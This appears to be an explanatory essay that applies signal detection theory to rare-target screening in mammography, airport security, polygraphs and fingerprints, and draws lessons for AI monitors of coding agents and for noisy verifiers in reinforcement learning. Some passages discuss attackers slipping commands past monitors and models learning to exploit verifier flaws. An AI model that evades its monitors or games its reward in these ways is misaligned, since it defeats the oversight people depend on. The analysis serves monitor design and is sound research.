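Extra misses could mean that people demand more evidence before they flag something, that they have become worse at telling targets from harmless objects, or that they stop looking too soon. Wolfe and Van Wert tried to separate these explanations in two experiments. Schneier (2010) reproduces their abstract in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*. In the first experiment, 98% of simulated bags contained a target. False alarms rose, and the rare "nothing here" answers became much slower. In the second, prevalence rose and fell smoothly over 1,000 trials. People's criterion for flagging a target and the time they took to answer "nothing here" changed with prevalence, but d′, which measures how well they told targets from harmless objects, did not.

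*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches at a prevalence of 1% to 30% with searches at 40% to 60%. The criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher at low prevalence (95% interval 1.5 to 2.1), while sensitivity differed by 0.13, a difference that could be zero. These are standard deviations between observers, not units on the evidence scale used for c. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

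The direction of the shift is better established than its size. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can be a sign that unimpressive results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria.

The mammogram study is less clear. Calculated from its rates, the criterion c was −0.28 in the laboratory and +0.16 in the clinic, so the radiologists were less willing to flag cases in the clinic. But d′ also fell, from about 1.8 to 1.4. With only 50 cases of each kind, that drop could easily be chance, though the radiologists may also have become less sensitive.

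Stopping early can look like a loss of sensitivity or a shift in criterion. For example, a reviewer might have evidence with a d′ of 2 and a criterion at 0.5, like the strict monitor in the first section, but approve 30% of cases without looking. The catch rate would fall from 93% to 65% and the false-reject rate from 31% to 22%. The formulas would then give a d′ of 1.2 and a c of +0.2, even though the reviewer still judges the cases they examine in the same way.

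Response times and eye movements can help show whether people miss rare targets because they stop searching too early or because they require more evidence before reporting one. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look directly at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. But *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) attributes misses in searches through moving displays mainly to the evidence people require, rather than to early stopping. The choice of remedy depends on the cause, because telling reviewers to flag more doubtful items doesn't help with items they never look at.

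### Why one laboratory study found no effect

In a 2003 laboratory study of radiologists, Gur and colleagues found that prevalence made no difference to the area under the ROC curve. This is what should happen if prevalence moves only the readers' criterion, because the area doesn't depend on where they put it. Evans and colleagues point out that when Gur and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that the readers' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence.

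The same goes for an experiment described in Health Imaging's *Radiology*. Radiologists read the same 30 chest X-rays twice, 15 of which showed nodules. Researchers had either told them to expect a certain number of abnormal films, between 9 and 22, or given them no number. The area under the curve did not change significantly, but that measure cannot detect a moved criterion. The experiment also changed only what the radiologists had been told, whereas the radiologists in the mammogram study had years of experience of how rare cancer is.

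The measure of sensitivity can also mislead in the other direction. *Disease prevalence and the index of detectability* (Kundel, 2000) surveyed 12 studies of lung cancer detection and found that d′ fell from 3.9 at the lowest prevalence to 1.4 at the highest. Taken literally, this would mean that radiologists see cancers better when they are rare. Kundel attributes the pattern to the evidence varying more for cancers than for healthy lungs, which gives an ROC slope of about 0.6 and makes d′ rise as the criterion does. This probably explains only part of the difference. With that slope, raising the criterion until false alarms fell from 20% to 0.1% would add about 0.9 to d′, much less than the 2.5 in the survey. The studies presumably also differed in how hard their cancers were to see.

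### When the shift is a mistake

By the cost rule, the criterion should rise if bad cases become rarer and the costs stay the same, so a higher criterion at low prevalence is not in itself an error. The table shows where two observers would set the criterion if both had the running example's d′ of 2 and adjusted perfectly to the base rate. One treats both errors as equally bad, and the other treats a false accept as 50 times as bad as a false reject.

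| Observer | Base rate | Criterion on the evidence | Bad cases missed | Good cases rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors equally bad | 50% | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
| Errors equally bad | 1% | 3.30 | 90% | 0.05% |
| False accept 50 times as bad | 50% | −0.96 | 0.2% | 83% |
| False accept 50 times as bad | 1% | 1.34 | 25.5% | 9% |

Both observers raise the criterion by 2.3 when the base rate falls, and both are right to, given how they weigh the errors. The first observer's 90% miss rate is a mistake only because the two kinds of error are not in fact equally harmful. So a rise in misses does not show that a screener is doing badly. That depends on whether the criterion is too high given how harmful each kind of error is.

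Wolfe's review argues that in cancer screening and airport security, fewer false alarms do not easily make up for more misses. The mammogram figures allow a rough check. With the laboratory's error rates instead of the clinic's, screeners would find 18 more of every 100 cancers and wrongly flag 7 more of every 100 healthy women. At a prevalence of 0.3%, that is about 130 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. The laboratory's rates would therefore be better only if missing a cancer is more than about 130 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be true, but the rise in misses from 12% to 30% does not show it. The figure of 130 is also uncertain, because the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant.

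### People adjust too little

Real people, unlike the idealised observers in the table, often move the criterion by less than the base rate warrants, especially when nobody tells them whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Lyu and others in which novices and experts searched for cancerous blood cells. Making those cells rare raised the criterion when people received feedback after each trial, but had no significant effect when they didn't.

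In some tasks, people even shift their criterion in the wrong direction as targets become rare. For example, when people judge dots ranging from blue to purple one at a time and one color becomes rare, they start to count borderline dots as that color. Researchers call this prevalence-induced concept change. A reviewer who made the same shift would reject more harmless actions as harmful ones became rarer.

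The radiologists' shift also looks small by this standard. If they had weighed misses and false alarms the same way in both settings, a fall in prevalence from 50% to 1% should have raised their criterion by about 3, given their d′, but it rose by 0.44. They may have weighed misses more heavily when real patients were involved, which would explain part of the gap, so the comparison doesn't cleanly measure how people respond to base rates.

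People also respond to payoffs, but perhaps not strongly enough. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) varied both how often targets appeared and how much reward they carried. Unequal rewards helped people detect the rare targets faster and more accurately than equal rewards did. When reward and prevalence favoured different targets, prevalence had the stronger effect. This suggests that telling reviewers a miss is serious may not fully offset months of seeing nothing wrong, although the study does not show how strongly an ideal observer would have responded to the rewards.

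Under-adjusting to the base rate and ignoring the costs push the criterion in opposite directions, so the two errors can cancel. If the first observer in the table raised the criterion from 1.00 by only 0.44, as the radiologists did, the daily cost in the running example would be about 2,180, close to the minimum of 2,165. This isn't reliable, because it depends on the particular costs and base rate.

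### Bursts of practice and inserted threats

Psychologists have found few remedies that work. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven in 2007, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only one improved the detection of rare targets. People searched for long stretches with rare targets and no feedback, interrupted by short bursts in which targets were common and they learned after each trial whether they were right. They then kept a lower criterion when targets became rare again. A version of this method also helped newly trained airport screeners.

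The bursts also increased false alarms, as expected if they mainly move the criterion. They are worth using only where the criterion was already too high.

The timing of feedback matters. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial made the prevalence effect larger, probably because nearly every message during a low-prevalence search confirms that there was nothing to find. During a burst, the messages make targets seem common. Showing reviewers a running tally of correct approvals could therefore make them less careful. Feedback can also make people flag too much, as exaggerated feedback about misses did in a mammography task by Kunar and others.

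Airports use a more permanent version of the idea. Threat image projection adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to the X-ray images of real bags while screeners are working. Screeners see more threats and get feedback that they almost never get from real ones, and the airport can measure their performance. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many airports follow EU rules under which a screener who catches too few projected threats must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

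The method depends on the fake threats looking real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged 34% of them to have a visible flaw or show an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were much more common in images of loose items in a tray (65%) than in images of bags (8%). If screeners learn to spot the flaws, their scores will overstate how well they find real threats.

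At that airport, screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. By contrast, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. The figures come from different tests, so the gap doesn't measure how misleading projected threats are. Still, a high catch rate for projected threats is weak evidence of a high catch rate for real ones.

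Inserted cases do not always help. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that, in a laboratory task, inserting cases led screeners to catch no more targets than having two people screen each case. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), also about inserted trials, describes the prevalence effect as stubborn.

Suppose a reviewer adjusts perfectly to the share of bad cases they see but treats both errors as equally bad. This reviewer would act as if a false accept were 50 times as bad as a false reject only if the stream contained 50 times as many bad cases. In the running example, that means adding 4,900 fake bad actions to the 10,000 real actions every day.

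### Paid testers approving an agent's commands

Users of coding agents now screen for rare targets too. An agent that asks permission before running commands shows its user a long series of prompts, nearly all of them harmless. Anthropic published a study of this in August 2026, in the announcement that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

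The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic ran the comparison and had a commercial interest in its result. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own code, so a wrong approval could not harm them. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which many people would expect to make them more alert.

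Figures from ordinary use suggest that other users can be as inattentive as paid testers. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, so they are willing to object to some things, but plans may give them more to object to. A high approval rate also does not prove carelessness, because if 3% of the commands were bad and users refused only those, they would approve 97%.

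The study gives no false-reject rate for the testers, so their sensitivity and criterion cannot be separated properly. If they refused about 3% of harmless prompts, as ordinary users did, their d′ would be roughly 0.8 and their c roughly 1.5. A tester with a d′ of 2 who caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands because of a high criterion would refuse about 0.1% of harmless ones. If the 3% guess is even roughly right, a high criterion does not fully explain the low catch rate, and many testers probably approved the command without reading it.

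The fall from 17% to 5% has several possible causes. After 50 harmless prompts, a tester has good reason to expect another harmless one, and may also be tired or bored. Each session contained only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different sessions and can't be used to work out how much each cause contributed. Whatever the cause, sending people more prompts is likely to make each approval weaker evidence that the command is safe.

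### Why reviewers should see a filtered stream

When a monitor accepts the safest cases without review, bad cases make up a larger share of those its reviewers see. With the escalation thresholds of 1% and 50% from the previous section, reviewers in the running example see 1,640 actions a day, of which 74, or 4.5%, are bad. If they reviewed every action, they would have about six times as much work, and only 1% of the actions would be bad.

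This should reduce the prevalence effect but is unlikely to remove it. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets in 2% to 5% of cases, so a queue with 4.5% bad actions is still in the range where people miss many targets. The cases the monitor passes on are also the doubtful ones, which may be harder for people too. Direct evidence from real screening would help. Evans and colleagues proposed inserting known cases at the second stage of breast screening, where doctors examine women flagged at the first stage and cancer is much more common.

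Raising the lower threshold would further increase the share of bad actions in the queue. If the monitor escalated only actions with a risk between 5% and 50%, reviewers would see about 380 a day, and one in eight would be bad. But the monitor would accept 43 bad actions a day without review instead of 16. The reviewer's miss rate, m in the three-way rule, therefore depends partly on the thresholds, and whoever sets them should measure it on the queue those thresholds produce.

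Some kinds of bad case can also be very rare even when bad cases are common overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of forbidden item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been less familiar or harder to recognise. Still, reviewers who often see reckless deletions could easily overlook the first attempt to leak a password.

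Inserted test cases can make up some of the difference, and they should include the rare kinds. Raising the share of bad cases to 10% would take about 1,000 fake bad actions a day in the unfiltered stream, but only about 100 in the reviewers' queue after filtering.

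## How screening programmes set their thresholds

A screener's decision threshold shifts with the cases they see, but their employer can counteract this with targets, rules and second readers. Breast-screening services, security agencies and crime laboratories have done this for decades. Their records show which consequences influence a threshold, including some that nobody meant to take into account.

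### American and British mammograms

Rebecca Smith-Bindman and colleagues compared 5.5 million screening mammograms from the United States and Britain. American radiologists recalled women for further tests twice as often as British ones, and American doctors performed two to three times as many open surgical biopsies. Yet the two countries found cancer at similar rates, according to UCSF's *US doctors perform more than twice as many surgical biopsies* (2003). The researchers projected that 40% to 50% of American women would have at least one false alarm in ten years of screening, compared with 15% in England. Recall rates still differ, at 10% to 12% per round in the United States, while organised European programmes generally aim for 3% to 7%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

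One explanation is that American doctors treat a missed cancer as a worse error than British doctors do. Later British figures allow a rough estimate of how much worse. AuntMinnie's *Less isn't always more with breast screening recall rate* reports that the NHS programme recalled 4.56% of women and found 8.1 cancers per 1,000 screened. Another 3.1 per 1,000 were interval cancers, which are found between screenings. So for every 1,000 women, the programme raised about 37 false alarms and missed about 3 of 11 cancers. If the evidence for women with and without cancer followed normal curves with equal spread, the British threshold would imply that missing a cancer is about 22 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. A threshold that doubled the recall rate would imply that it is about 55 times as bad.

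But doubling the recall rate on the same ROC curve should also find more cancers, about 9.4 per 1,000 instead of 8.1, and Smith-Bindman's team saw no clear gain. American readers may have been less skilled, since US rules required them to read only 480 mammograms a year, whereas British radiologists had to read at least 5,000. The comparison may also favour Britain because the NHS screens women every three years. *An analysis of screen-detected invasive cancers by grade* notes that this may raise the number of cancers found at each screening compared with yearly or two-yearly programmes. Recall and detection rates alone therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from the threshold.

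The researchers also noted that lawsuits over missed cancers are more common in the United States, and speculated that American radiologists recall women on slight suspicion to avoid being sued. If so, the American threshold reflects the doctor's legal risk as well as the patient's health. Anyone who infers a cost ratio from an existing threshold should ask whom each kind of error would harm.

British screening targets include both high detection and low recall. More commonly, programmes set a maximum recall rate but no minimum. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Fewer mammography recalls associated with higher rates of breast cancers found between screenings* describes British data in which lower recall was associated with more interval cancers, and the radiologist Elizabeth Burnside argues that programmes also need a minimum recall rate.

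Raising recall rates also achieves little beyond a certain point. Modelling for England suggests that recalling 7% of women at their first screening and 4% at later ones is enough to find 99% of the cancers that screening can detect. Above those rates, the few extra finds are mostly low- and intermediate-grade abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts. Missing one of those presumably does less harm than missing an average cancer. A threshold should reflect the harm done by the misses near it, which the average over all misses can overstate. For a security monitor, the average could instead understate that harm, because a capable attacker would try to make the most harmful actions look only mildly suspicious.

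### Telling skill from threshold

*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021) shows how to separate a doctor's skill from their threshold. It studies 5.5 million chest X-rays that radiologists checked for pneumonia in the emergency departments of US veterans' hospitals. Which radiologist read an X-ray depended largely on who was available when the patient arrived, so different radiologists at the same hospital saw similar patients on average.

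The researchers knew how often each radiologist diagnosed pneumonia. To estimate misses, they counted undiagnosed patients who returned within ten days and were found to have pneumonia. They could not count false alarms, because once a patient has taken antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether they ever had pneumonia.

Those two counts are still enough to rank some pairs of radiologists. Suppose A and B each see 1,000 similar patients, of whom an unknown number N have pneumonia:

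| | Radiologist A | Radiologist B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients diagnosed | 120 | 100 |
| Cases missed | 15 | 5 |
| Correct diagnoses | N − 15 | N − 5 |
| False alarms | 135 − N | 105 − N |

A finds 10 fewer cases than B and raises 30 more false alarms, whatever N is. If A and B differed only in their thresholds, A would do better on one of those figures and worse on the other, so A must be less skilled. The same is true if A diagnoses fewer patients than B, as long as A's extra misses outnumber the difference in diagnoses. If A had diagnosed 20 more patients and missed fewer cases, the two could have been equally skilled.

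The real radiologists resembled A and B. Those who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed it more often, which could not happen if they differed only in their thresholds. Moving patients from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of miss rates to one at the 90th would raise the share sent home with undiagnosed pneumonia from 0.2% to 1.8%. In Chan and colleagues' full model, skill explains 39% of the variation in diagnoses and 78% of the variation in outcomes.

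The model also estimates that the average radiologist treats a miss as 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis, with ratios ranging from 5.6 at the 10th percentile to 7.9 at the 90th. These ratios are less reliable than the ranking by skill because they depend on each radiologist choosing the best threshold for their own skill, which someone who overrates their skill would not do.

If misses are worse than false alarms, a less skilled reader may be right to flag more cases. The same is true in the running example, where the best policy rejects about 510 actions a day at a d′ of 3 and about 1,190 at a d′ of 1.5. Limiting the weaker monitor to 510 rejections would raise its daily cost from about 3,050 to about 3,310. The effect reverses for very weak monitors when bad cases are rare. At a d′ of 0.5, the best policy rejects only about 540 actions, because the evidence is seldom strong enough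 to justify a rejection.

Chan and colleagues conclude that making every radiologist diagnose at the same rate could leave patients worse off, and that improving skill could do much more good. Their argument applies to a uniform rejection rate or a uniform cutoff on the evidence, but not to a uniform threshold on a calibrated probability, which by the cost rule is 1/51 for all three of the monitors above. A company with several monitors can therefore give them all the same probability threshold, as long as it recalibrates each one and lets their rejection rates differ.

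American mammography fits the same pattern. Its readers are less practised, and they recall more patients without clearly finding more cancers. In Chan and colleagues' data, too, radiologists who read more chest X-rays were more skilled.

### Sweden's trial of AI-supported screening

Better evidence can reduce misses at the same threshold. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. A trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to that procedure or to screening with AI support (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*).

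In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores. Radiologists still made every recall decision.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
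| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI group had a higher catch rate at the same false-alarm rate, which can't be achieved by moving the threshold along a single ROC curve. In signal detection terms, d′ was about 3.0 with AI support and 2.8 without. The trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the marks on the images and how much from giving risky cases a second reader, since both changed together. Radiologists also had less to read, which matters because breast radiologists are in short supply, according to Lund University.

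The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the upper limit of 18% only just met that standard.

The published rates imply that radiologists found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. That is 1.4 more cancers found per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced before the next screening. Finding some of them early may have saved lives, while others might never have caused harm. The extra detections did not require many more recalls. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the recall rate was 2.2% with AI support and 2.0% without it.

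An AI monitor's catch rate can rise in the same way. Each newly found bad case adds to both the cases caught and the known total, while bad cases that nobody finds are left out of both. To compare two monitors fairly, a team needs labels that don't depend on what either monitor flagged.

Errors in the score or threshold also do less harm when the score sets the number of readers than when it decides whether to accept or reject. A cancer with a misleadingly low score still went to one radiologist, who could recall the woman. A poorly placed threshold in such a system wastes some reading time or loses some second opinions, whereas a monitor that accepts low-scoring actions without review has no reviewer to catch a misleadingly low score.

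### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions, and an examiner uses the recording to judge whether the person is lying. The US Department of Energy used it to vet employees at its laboratories. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates the difficulty of such screening using an imaginary workforce of 10,000 that includes 10 spies. It assumes a test with an area under the ROC curve of 0.90, which is better than the council expected of real polygraphs.

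The first three columns of figures below come from the council's example or follow directly from it. The last column is the cost ratio at which each threshold would be best, assuming the evidence follows two normal curves with equal spread.

| Threshold | Spies caught | Loyal employees who fail | Loyal employees per spy caught | Implied C_FA / C_FR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 8 | 1,598 | 200 | about 890 |
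| Lenient | 2 | 39 | 20 | about 42 |

This imaginary test separates the two groups almost as well as the running example's monitor, which has an area of 0.92. Most of the difficulty comes from spies being ten times rarer than bad actions. The council calculated that if the same test were given to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, 83% to 98% of those who failed would be guilty. Among the employees, at most 5% of those who failed would be spies.

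On the cost rule alone, either threshold could be worth using. The lenient one is better than no test if missing a spy is more than about 20 times as bad as failing a loyal employee. The suspicious one catches six more spies but fails 1,559 more loyal employees, so it is better than the lenient one if missing a spy is more than 260 times as bad. Missing a spy with access to nuclear secrets might well be that bad.

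The council nevertheless called it an unacceptable choice and concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for vetting employees. One reason was that there was no better test to separate the 8 spies from the 1,598 others. A woman with a suspicious mammogram can have a biopsy, but an employee who fails a polygraph faces a long investigation or a stalled career. The threat of failing could also hurt morale and discourage people from applying.

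Another reason was the danger of false confidence. Under the lenient threshold, eight of the ten spies pass, and officials who trust the result may relax other precautions. The National Research Council considered this a threat to national security in itself. The cost rule omits this danger because it counts only the harm done by each wrong verdict, and false confidence comes from having the test at all. The same omission could matter for AI monitors if developers gave an agent wider access because it was being monitored.

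The hypothetical figures were also optimistic, because spies have good reason to learn how to beat the test and the council found enough evidence to worry that they could. Agencies also had no settled definition of a correct result. They sometimes judged the test by whether it detected serious violations and sometimes by whether it drew admissions of violations of any size, so nobody could work out its error rates from their records.

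Few employees failed the polygraph, which suggests that agencies preferred lenient thresholds. The National Research Council accepted that a lenient test might still deter spies or prompt confessions, but those benefits depend on people believing in the test, whether or not it is accurate. It advised agencies that kept the polygraph to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. It wrote that elected officials or the people they designate should decide how to weigh the errors, because the decision depends on values as well as science.

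### Fingerprints and the inconclusive verdict

Fingerprint examiners put more weight on avoiding false alarms, because a false match can help convict an innocent person. They declare a match only on strong evidence, so they miss more of the true ones. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* describes experiments in which experts made few false matches but substantially more misses. *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* reports a similar test with palm prints, in which 226 examiners had a false-match rate of 0.7% and wrongly ruled out a true match 9.5% of the time.

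The preference for avoiding false matches is deliberate, but examiners know less about how often they err. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* describes an earlier survey of 183 forensic examiners from several disciplines. They believed false matches were the rarer error because their fields try harder to avoid them, but 79% could not name a source for their error-rate estimates.

Examiners can also call a comparison inconclusive. This verdict covers a middle band like the one in the three-way rule, but the case does not necessarily go to anyone else. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) retested 72 examiners on 25 pairs of prints each, about seven months after the first test. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their matches and 90.1% of their exclusions. Most of the changed decisions became inconclusive rather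 than switching to the opposite verdict.

A middle band could do the same for an AI judge. The code reviewers that Kudum and colleagues tested gave different scores on identical calls. This variation can turn an accept into a reject when there is only one threshold. A wide enough middle band would mean that it more often turns a firm verdict into an escalation, though it would also require more reviews.

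Inconclusive verdicts make error rates harder to interpret. Suppose examiners compare 100 pairs of prints that truly match and declare 60 matches, 5 exclusions and 35 inconclusives. The miss rate is 5% of all pairs, 7.7% of the pairs with a definite answer, or 40% if anything short of a match counts as a miss.

Researchers disagree about which figure to use. In *Reply to Kukucka*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) defend counting inconclusive verdicts in their study of handwriting examiners as neither errors nor correct answers. In the fingerprint example, this would give 5% wrong and 60% right. Kukucka had objected that this method effectively treats inconclusives as correct. Dror and Langenburg take a stricter position, summarised in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*. They would not allow an inconclusive verdict when the prints contain enough information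 for a definite answer, because it lets examiners avoid a difficult decision.

An examiner who called every hard pair inconclusive would lower the first two miss rates without finding any more matches. A developer could make a monitor look better in the same way, by having it abstain on hard cases. Reporting the shares of bad cases that the monitor rejects, accepts and abstains on would prevent this, as would reporting the same shares for good cases.

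### What carries over to AI monitors

A monitor that blocks a coding agent's commands shares some of mammography's advantages, since a false reject is often easy to correct. But a monitor that looks for deliberate sabotage or data theft is closer to the polygraph, because its targets are very rare and may be trying to fool it. The same company may run both kinds, and a threshold that suits one could be far too strict or too lenient for the other.

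In some ways an AI monitor is easier to manage than a staff of radiologists. Radiologists differ in skill and get tired, while every copy of one model applies the same threshold and reads the thousandth command as carefully as the first. The company can also replay old cases at a new threshold before adopting it, whereas a screening service has to change the habits of many radiologists. Chan and colleagues' objection to uniform rejection rates mostly doesn't apply to copies of one model doing the same task, but it does apply when the company uses models from several developers or when one model is much better at some tasks than others.

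However, copies of one model also share errors. A second radiologist may notice what the first overlooked, but a second copy given the same prompt and case will mostly overlook it again. If the two copies' misses have a correlation of 0.9, adding the second would cut a 20% miss rate only to 18%, by the earlier formula for correlated misses. An attacker who finds one command that gets past the monitor can also use it against every customer.

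A second reader helps more if it is a different kind of reader from the first. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* tested an AI system on 249,402 Danish screenings. The researchers set one of its thresholds so that it caught the same share of cancers as the average first radiologist. This makes the comparison fair, but it also copies whatever balance of errors the radiologists had. At that threshold, the AI flagged 1,166 of the cancers that screening had found and 126 of the interval cancers, while the first radiologists flagged 1,252 and 39. The totals were almost identical, at 1,292 and 1,291, but many of the cancers were different ones.

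People do not automatically make good use of that difference. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that showing radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading of the image. Unless such mistakes can be corrected, the paper recommends giving most cases to either a person or the AI alone, rather than to a person assisted by the AI. The Swedish trial had a better result with assisted radiologists, so the recommendation may not hold everywhere. A company could test it on its own reviewers by comparing their verdicts on similar cases with and without the monitor's score.

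## Verdicts used as training labels or as counts

A developer can use a monitor's verdicts to decide what happens to individual cases, to reward or penalise a model in training, or to estimate how often something goes wrong by counting them. The consequences of false positives and false negatives differ between these uses, so a threshold that suits one use may be poor for another.

### Random errors shrink the reward

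In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to the same problem, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and training makes answers like the accepted ones more likely. The verifier may be a set of software tests, a program that compares the answer with a key, or an AI judge. Here, wrong answers are the bad cases and right answers are the good ones.

Suppose an accepted answer earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0. On average, a good answer earns 1 minus the false-reject rate, and a bad answer earns 1 minus the catch rate. The gap between them is

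(1 − false-reject rate) − (1 − catch rate) = catch rate − false-reject rate = J

J is known as Youden's index. If a verifier rejects 80% of bad answers and 10% of good ones, the average reward is 0.9 for a good answer and 0.2 for a bad one, so J is the difference, 0.7. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. When J is 0, good and bad answers receive the same average reward, and when J is negative, bad answers receive more.

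In the running example, the monitor's J peaks at 0.68 when the criterion is 1, where the two evidence curves cross. The costs and the base rate don't affect where this peak falls. The cost-optimal criterion of 1.34 gives a J almost as high, 0.66. But if the monitor rejects only at a probability of 50% or more, it accepts nine in ten bad actions and J falls to about 0.10, so its verdicts would make very weak training labels.

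Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested the effect of J by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems and flipping the test results at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. The results are averages over five runs:

| Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
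| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Their theory predicts that a positive J below 1 only slows learning, so a J of 0.5 would roughly double the number of steps needed. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually catch up. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that noisy runs would not catch up if training also penalises the model for drifting from its starting version, as is often done, because random errors then lower the level at which the model settles.

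J also only partly predicts how much noise a model can tolerate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment that flipped the rewards for a fixed share of maths questions. With 40% flipped (J = 0.2), a Qwen model still reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% without noise. A Llama model collapsed with 30% flipped (J = 0.4).

### Which random error hurts more

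In the two rows of the table where J is 0.3, accepting bad answers did more damage than rejecting good ones. Part of the reason may lie in the training method, GRPO, which divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards for the same problem. If the verifier accepts a share q of all answers, the gap becomes

J / √(q(1 − q))

At the start of training, when 12.8% of answers were right, the verifier with only false rejects accepted about 4% of answers, which gives a gap of 1.56. The verifier with only false accepts accepted 74%, which gives a gap of 0.68. Once the model gets 90% of answers right, the gap is 0.68 with only false rejects and 1.76 with only false accepts. By this arithmetic, false accepts slow training more when the model is weak, and false rejects slow it more when the model is strong.

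*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) also varied the false-accept and false-reject rates separately, while training two models to add and subtract long decimals. When the verifier accepted half of the bad answers at random, Qwen3-1.7B reached 82.2% accuracy and OLMo3-7B reached 87.4%. When it rejected half of the good answers at random, they reached 84.1% and 80.0%. False rejects were clearly worse for OLMo, which gets 93.5% with a perfect verifier. False accepts were slightly worse for Qwen, but that difference is small enough to be chance.

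The largest grid of error rates cannot settle the question. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model on programming problems with 25 combinations of false-accept and false-reject rates, from 5% to 50% each. They applied each error to all of a problem's answers at once. Every answer then gets 0 if only the false rejects occur, or 1 if only the false accepts occur. Either way, the answers no longer differ in reward, so the model learns nothing from them. Plesner and colleagues point out that swapping the two rates therefore has essentially no effect on what the model learns. Swapped pairs still differed by up to 2.6 points, in no consistent direction, which gives an idea of how much single training runs vary by chance.

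In their other experiments, reward errors lowered the best validation score more when they were scattered across answers than when they were grouped by problem. Flipping 10% of the rewards one answer at a time lowered the score from 0.900 to 0.864. Flipping all the rewards for 10% of problems lowered it only to 0.891, although J was the same in both cases.

### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

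The errors so far have been random, so the model could not influence them. Suppose now that a verifier is perfect except that it accepts any answer containing a certain word, and that 2% of bad answers contain it. The catch rate is 98% and J is 0.98. But bad answers with the word get the same reward as good ones, so the model may learn to use it. If the word ends up in every answer, the catch rate and J both fall to zero, and J measured before training can't be used to predict this.

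Egashira and colleagues built several verifiers of this kind. The table gives the accuracy of the trained models, which started at 20.6% and 16.2%:

| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects right answers written in a common maths format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers not written in that format | 85.1% | 84.6% |
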